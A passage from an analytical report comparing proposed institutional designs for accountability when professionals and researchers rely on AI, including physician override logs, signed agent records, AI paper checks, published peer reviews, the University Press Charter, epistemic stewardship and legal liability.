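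Licensing bodies can at least examine people without AI to check whether they have learned. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website that doesn't prevent AI use. Two users can produce equally good work there even though one has learned much more. Yao linked their records to the entry lists of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results suggest that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside their own practice and screen out those who use it as a substitute.

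Such tests need supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite stricter warnings. An entrance examination also can't show whether someone still has the skill 20 years later. For that, a hospital would need to keep measuring its physicians' work without AI, which it can't do if it leaves the program on for every patient. Budzyń and colleagues could make this measurement because the Polish centres switched the program off on some days.

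## Proposed designs for accountability and transparency

Researchers, publishers and companies have proposed several designs for institutions that depend on AI. In one, a hospital would routinely collect data on how well its physicians work without AI, so it would not have to wait for a trial to find out. Most of the designs have not been implemented, and the few that have been tried and measured are narrow, such as ICML's hidden phrases for reviewers and the traffic light that warned physicians about doubtful advice.

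### Recording what professionals do with AI advice

To find out whether its physicians catch an AI system's mistakes, a hospital needs to record four things about each case: the physician's judgement before she sees the AI's advice, the advice itself, her final decision, and what the patient turned out to have, which may take months to learn. The hospital can then calculate how accurate she is without advice, with correct advice, and with incorrect advice.

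A hospital would learn little from counting overrides without tracking outcomes, though it would take less work. A 2% override rate could mean that a physician trusts the AI too much, or that the AI is wrong in 2% of cases. In the MASAI trial, radiologists declined to call back about 61% of the women in the AI program's highest-risk group, and screening still improved.

Even full records provide little evidence of how well one person handles wrong advice from an AI. Suppose a physician sees 400 cases a year with an AI that is right 95% of the time. Only 20 of those cases show how she responds to wrong advice. If she gets half of them right, her true rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%. Twenty such physicians would together have 400 of these cases, which would narrow the range for the group's average to about 45% to 55%. A hospital could therefore use the records to monitor a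 department, but hardly to rank its staff. Deliberately adding known errors to the AI's advice would produce more cases, provided the software disclosed each error before anybody acted on it.

All this takes staff time and exposes physicians to legal risk. A claimant's lawyer could use a log of overrides against a physician who had followed a wrong recommendation or ignored a right one. This gives physicians a reason to let the AI's answer stand, or to enter it as their own first impression. Keeping the log out of disciplinary files would help, though whether the hospital could also keep it out of court would depend on local law.

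Supervised tests of physicians working without AI avoid that problem because no patient is involved. They would show whether a physician can still do the task, but not whether she checks the AI's output in routine work. There seems to be no trial of whether either kind of monitoring improves care.

### Agents that people can prove wrong

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Nahema Marchal and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind or Google Research, starts with the AI itself rather than with monitoring staff. It argues that AI agents that look for, create and pass on knowledge with little human direction should be competent, falsifiable and honest.

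To assess competence, experts would agree on a minimum standard in each field and test an agent against it before release. The agent would have to distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and explain why a dispute exists, for instance because data are missing. It would also have to keep up with events. For example, after learning of a new pope, it should revise its account of the Catholic Church's positions.

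Falsifiability means that an agent gives its conclusions in a form that others can refute. On request, it would explain which tools it used, how it chose its sources, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and when its conclusion would no longer hold. If it advised that a drug was safe, for example, it might name the rate of side effects that would change its answer. This is close to what Koskinen expects of a colleague, but it helps only if the explanation is true. Marchal and colleagues concede that the reasoning a model writes out can be a rationalisation after the fact, and that a faithful account depends on advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

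One proposal defines honesty by an agent's behaviour, whatever its inner state. An honest agent avoids false statements, admits the limits of its knowledge and revises its views. Part of this is easy to measure. For example, about 80% of the answers an agent gives with 80% confidence should be right.

Under the framework, each of these agents would carry a credential, a cryptographically signed identity that might name its owner, model version and main training data. When one agent asked another for information, a log would record the question, its purpose, the answer and a summary of how the second agent arrived at it. If two trusted agents disagreed, a third could examine both logs and decide between them. Someone who found an error in a report could use these records to trace it to the agent that introduced it.

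The main difficulty is that every agent along the way has to take part. If a share *p* of agents keep signed records, and a report passes through *k* agents picked at random, then

chance of a complete record = *p*ᵏ.

If 80% of agents took part and the chain had five links, a third of reports would have a complete record; with 95% taking part, 77% would. Marchal and colleagues recognise that opt-outs by major developers would leave the system full of gaps, and that people could use a missing label to discredit honest work. They also accept that such records show who made something but don't guarantee that the maker is trustworthy. The third agent that settles disagreements is an independent check only if it doesn't share a model with either party.

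Besides the records, they propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them as a reference for checking other claims. Research libraries are the closest existing equivalent. In an AI policy of September 2026, Oxford's Bodleian Libraries (2026) promise always to prioritise the integrity, provenance and long-term value of their collections, though the policy sets out principles and leaves the procedures to other guidance.

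Zhao and colleagues found that peer review misses most invented references, so a sanctuary that accepted journal papers without further vetting would include those references too. Sealing the collection at a date before LLMs would keep them out, but the collection would become outdated. For example, a computer science sanctuary sealed in 2022 would still include claims that many problems are hard, based on a hypothesis that AI refuted this October.

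No part of the framework has been tested empirically as a safeguard for institutions. The proposal comes from Google's own staff, so it counts in its favour that developers would pay for the credentials and logs. But a company of Google's size could bear those costs more easily than a university group building its own agent, which is a good reason for someone else to write the standards. Marchal and colleagues partly agree, since they want the rules to come from public participation and not from AI developers.

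### An AI check for every paper

A research institute could act much sooner. According to the Inter-American Development Bank's *How AI Is Affecting the Production and Credibility of Knowledge* (2026), a postdoc at Singapore's Centre for Quantum Technologies spent a weekend with an AI tool that costs $250 a month and produced a complete paper. He checked every line and found no errors. The centre's director, José Ignacio Latorre, then proposed requiring an AI check of every paper and giving every researcher premium AI access. He left open whether the centre should accept an AI as an author. These proposals are Latorre's, not the bank's policy, and the article reports no results from them.

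The first rule costs much less than the second. AAAI's five-stage AI review cost under $1 a paper, while access costs $250 a month, or $3,000 a year, for each researcher. An institution with little money might adopt only the first rule. Its researchers would then receive AI reviews of their papers without having access to the AI while writing. The Inter-American Development Bank has reason to care about this because Latin America spends 0.57% of its GDP on research, compared with 2.55% in Europe and North America.

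Access may not be enough to help people publish. The same article describes an analysis of nearly 7,000 manuscripts submitted to the journal *Organization Science*. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and writing quality fell. Newcomers to the field and people whose first language isn't English were the most likely to use AI, but their chances of publication did not improve. However, they may have used AI mainly to write, whereas Latorre's first rule is about checking.

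There is good evidence that AI reviewers find real faults, but a universal check creates a problem that existing studies don't address. A sensible author will run the check before submitting, correct what it finds, and repeat this until it finds nothing. If the journal then runs the same model, the paper will pass even if it has faults the model can't detect. In the earlier example of copied checkers, the paper would still contain the roughly ten errors that every copy misses. A clean result would show only that the author had been diligent, so to learn anything about the paper, the journal would need a different model, preferably one that makes different mistakes.

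### Reviews that anyone can read

Checking a result with AI doesn't make anyone accountable for it. The bank's article argues that an institution's publications now have value because somebody is accountable for their accuracy. Publishing the referees' reports is one way to move towards that accountability.

Poon's *Beyond disclosure* argues for making AI declarations public. Poon is publishing and editorial director of XSci, a preprint platform, and the article is promotional content, so he has an interest in the answer, but his argument is sound. When a platform publishes an author's AI declaration with her paper, anyone can compare the two. A referee's declaration belongs to a report that almost nobody outside the journal will see, so outsiders can't check it. Some journals already publish referee reports, including *Nature Communications* since 2016 (for all its papers since 2022), *eLife*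 since 2023 and *Nature* since 2025. They could publish the referee's AI declaration with each one.

Publishing peer reviews would let readers see whether a criticism fits the paper, and let researchers study whether reviews of the same paper miss the same faults. But if a review is anonymous, only the editor can hold the reviewer to account. If the journal names the reviewer, a graduate student may go easy on a paper by a professor whose support she will need later. The journal could avoid this by instead naming the editor, who made the decision to accept the paper.

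Referees bear most of the burden, and editors already send more invitations to get fewer reviews. Poon proposes moving part of the work to an earlier stage. On XSci, authors choose among several AI reviewers before they submit to a journal, revise their paper, and can then ask a human expert to certify it. The expert judges whether the paper, after normal revision, could appear in the journals the authors are aiming at. This requires predicting what editors will accept, which is hard, and the certification doesn't establish that the results are right.

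Authors on XSci also decide whether the AI reports on their papers stay public. Suppose each of four AI reviewers gives a flawed paper a clean report 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. An author who runs all four and keeps only the best report public has a 59% chance of showing readers a clean one (1 − 0.8⁴). The platform could prevent this by publishing either all the reports on a paper or none.

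### The University Press Charter

Publishers can also make promises together. In November 2026, seven university presses, led by Cambridge and Bristol, launched the University Press Charter. The founders' release, *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing* (Lord, 2026), gives 108 signatories from 26 countries. *AUPresses Welcomes Announcement of University Press Charter* (Association of University Presses, 2026) reports that 138 publishers from 31 countries had signed since the founders began circulating the text.

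Signatories commit to putting quality and integrity first, being more open about their services and choices, developing responsible approaches to AI, widening participation in scholarship around the world, supporting responsible assessment of research, and working with the communities they serve. On AI, the founders say that human judgement should stay at the centre.

As the founders summarise them, the commitments contain no number, deadline or penalty, and none requires a named person to take responsibility for a book or an article. A press could probably satisfy the commitment on AI by putting a policy on its website. He and Bu's study of journals gives little reason to expect such a policy to achieve much.

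The charter also leaves out the publishers that worry its founders most, because the founders invite only university presses and other university-based publishers to sign. Mandy Hill, the managing director of Cambridge University Press, says that some publishers don't prioritize rigorous peer review and that this reduces trust in published work. A press that keeps its promise by rejecting weak manuscripts may lose them, and the income they bring, to a competitor that hasn't signed.

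Signatories can also withdraw easily. On 14 October 2026, the Society of Authors, which represents British writers, announced a charter on AI in the creative industries. *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* (Davis, 2026) presented it as a "small step". A week later, the Society left the charter to listen to its members' concerns, according to *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (Davis, 2026).

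The presses may achieve more as a pressure group. Albanese (2026) reports in *Facing Uncertainty, University Press ‘Charter’ Calls for a Commitment to Scholarly Publishing* that several British presses and the London School of Economics are planning joint talks with funders, universities and policymakers. Funders can attach conditions to their money, which would apply to authors whichever publisher they chose. The Association of University Presses also writes that the founders invite signatories to show what steps they have taken. If each press published the same few figures every year, such as how many manuscripts had their references checked and how many corrections it issued, outsiders could at least see which presses were keeping the promise.

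### Epistemic stewardship

Granata (2025), in *Notes on a sociology of generative knowledge*, proposes more specific duties called "epistemic stewardship". Researchers would use standard disclosure documents to record the data and prompts behind a result, which parts of the work people began and which a machine assisted, and who remained responsible for interpretation and error. Set conditions would trigger an independent replication of an AI-assisted claim. Institutions would also organise regular challenges, including by red teams that try to find flaws in a result before others rely on it.

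When an AI-assisted analysis misleads people, Granata wants the institution to find the step that failed. The dataset may have been unrepresentative, the prompt may have suggested the answer, or reviewers may have waived replication because the finding was new and exciting. Because each fault has a different remedy, this is a better response than blaming the machine or the person who signed the analysis. However, the institution will sometimes trace the failure to the model itself, which raises Koskinen's problem again.

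In principle, stewardship serves all four abilities, since it covers provenance, quality, responsibility and correction. But it depends on institutions still being able to enforce disclosure. Granata states this assumption and also excludes proprietary systems that forbid outside audits, citing OpenAI's as an example. Most AI use in journals apparently goes undeclared, so the assumption fails in the field the proposal was written for.

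Replication triggers could make matters worse if they depend on disclosure. Disclosure already pays an author only if the chance of exposure, *q*, exceeds *d*/*e*, the cost of disclosure divided by that of exposure. If disclosure also sets off a replication that costs her *r* in time and worry, the condition becomes

*q* > (*d* + *r*) / *e*.

Suppose again that exposure hurts her twice as much as disclosure, and that a replication hurts her half as much as disclosure. The chance of exposure at which honesty is in her interest then rises from one half to three quarters.

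It would be better to tie replication to something the author can't hide, such as the use of her paper in a clinical guideline, or a random draw. Replicating a random 5% of the 4,452 economics articles that Schwartz and colleagues examined would take about 223 replications, a little over twice the number of teams in the 2024 experiment on AI-assisted reproduction. That seems feasible for a whole discipline, if not for one journal, and the replicators could accept Pielke's condition and publish their own code. Granata calls for comparative studies of stewardship designs, which would have to include the choice of what triggers a replication.

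### Rival intermediaries

Most people hear about research from reporters, podcasters, think tanks and campaign groups rather than from journals. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* calls these sources knowledge intermediaries and compares two ways of holding them accountable. In the centralised design, AI checks what they publish and demotes or removes what it classes as misinformation. In the decentralised design, many human intermediaries challenge each other, and AI is one more participant.

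The paper's running example is the phrase "killer vaccine". The European Medicines Agency records about one death following vaccination for every 100,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine, and the vaccine did not necessarily cause those deaths. Someone could quote this figure accurately and still mislead people with the phrase. A filter that checks statements one by one might let this through, while a stricter one might also remove honest discussion of side effects.

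The objection to the central filter is that any attempt to show it is reliable is circular. Its designers would have to know that what it removes really is misinformation, and for that they would already need a reliable way to identify misinformation, which is what the filter was supposed to be. They could defer to expert consensus, but experts agree most on easy questions, change their minds, and sometimes accept a common position for practical reasons despite their doubts.

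The circularity arises only where nobody has another way to find the answer, as the paper acknowledges. Researchers can test a fact-checking system on planted errors, or on questions settled only after it was built, much as assessors tested AlphaFold 2 on unpublished protein structures. So the argument has little force for claims like "this reference exists". It is much stronger for disputes about how to weigh a small risk, where no test set could contain the right answers.

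*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* acknowledges a weakness in competition among people, which it calls the "symmetry problem". A bad intermediary can copy whatever a good one does to win an audience's trust. The paper argues that usually no mark distinguishes the two, and that pretending to have one is worse than admitting this and letting the argument continue.

In the argument over Saez and Zucman, people exchanged opinions about who deserved trust, which took little effort, but apparently nobody did the recalculations. Open contest seems to need somebody whose job is to check. It also needs independent rivals, because two newspapers that consult the same LLM may print the same mistake. Marchal and colleagues suggest a "marketplace of epistemic models" in which users choose among AI systems with different philosophies. That would add variety, though many users would presumably choose the system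 that agrees with them.

### Who pays for a mistake

None of these designs settles who compensates a person harmed by a false claim. The redress Marchal and colleagues describe is logging changes to models and retracting false outputs. Proposals that assign legal consequences, such as New York's bill on judges who use invented legal authority and draft Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, mostly concern the courts.

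A penalty encourages checking only if the expected loss is larger than the cost of the check. If *c* is that cost, *q* the chance of being caught and *L* the full penalty, a person who thinks only of money checks when

*q* × *L* > *c*.

A lawyer could look up the brief's 30 citations in 15 minutes or read them properly in 15 hours. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the lookup costs $50 and the reading $3,000. The median fine for lawyers is also $3,000, so a lawyer certain of being caught would break even by skipping the reading. If the chance of being caught were one in four, the penalty would have to exceed $12,000 to make the reading worthwhile. Suspensions and lost clients make the real penalty larger than the fine, but in general liability is likely to encourage cheap checks much more readily than expensive ones.

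A reasonable division would hold professionals liable for skipping checks they could have made, and developers liable for faults that recur across many users, like those of the Epic Sepsis Model. This is because professionals can't prevent faults inside a model, and developers can't see whether a particular lawyer read the cases she cited. Someone would still have to show which kind of fault had occurred, and good provenance records would help.

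### How the designs compare

| Design | Who bears the cost | Abilities it serves | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of overrides and unaided tests | Hospitals, firms and their staff | Judging quality, correction | Experiments show what to measure; no trial of the monitoring itself | Staff may fear the log and adapt to it |
| Trustworthy agents, signed records and sanctuaries | AI developers, libraries | Mainly provenance, also correction | No test | One developer that opts out breaks the chain |
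| AI check for every paper, with equal access | Research institutions | Judging quality | AI reviewers find many real faults; no results from Singapore | A model passes the faults it cannot see |
| Published reviews | Referees and editors | Answerability, correction | Several journals publish them; effect on AI misuse unknown | Referees are already scarce |
| University Press Charter | The presses | Answerability, if presses act on it | None yet; similar policies had no visible effect | No penalty, and commercial publishers stay outside |
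| Epistemic stewardship | Authors and replicators | All four | None as a package | Depends on honest disclosure and may discourage it |
| Rival human intermediaries | Journalists and their readers | Correction | No data; one discouraging case | Bad intermediaries can copy good ones |
| Legal liability | Whoever signs, perhaps developers | Answerability | Invented citations keep arriving despite fines | Careful checking often costs more than the fine |

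Some of these proposals conflict, so an institution could not simply adopt them all. Checking every paper with AI means giving unpublished work to a company, which is why ICML let reviewers use only LLMs that don't train on what they receive. Signed logs and the kind of edit history that NeurIPS demanded expose a scholar's drafts and false starts, and Marchal and colleagues themselves warn that records of who made what could be used for surveillance. A hospital's log of overrides contains patients' data as well as physicians' mistakes. Letting auditors inspect drafts and logs without publishing them would ease the conflict between transparency and confidentiality, but it would not help with referees' reports, which are published so that anyone can read them. Equal access can also conflict with independent checking, because the cheapest way to provide it is one subscription for everybody,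 and authors, referees and reporters who all use the same model no longer check one another independently.
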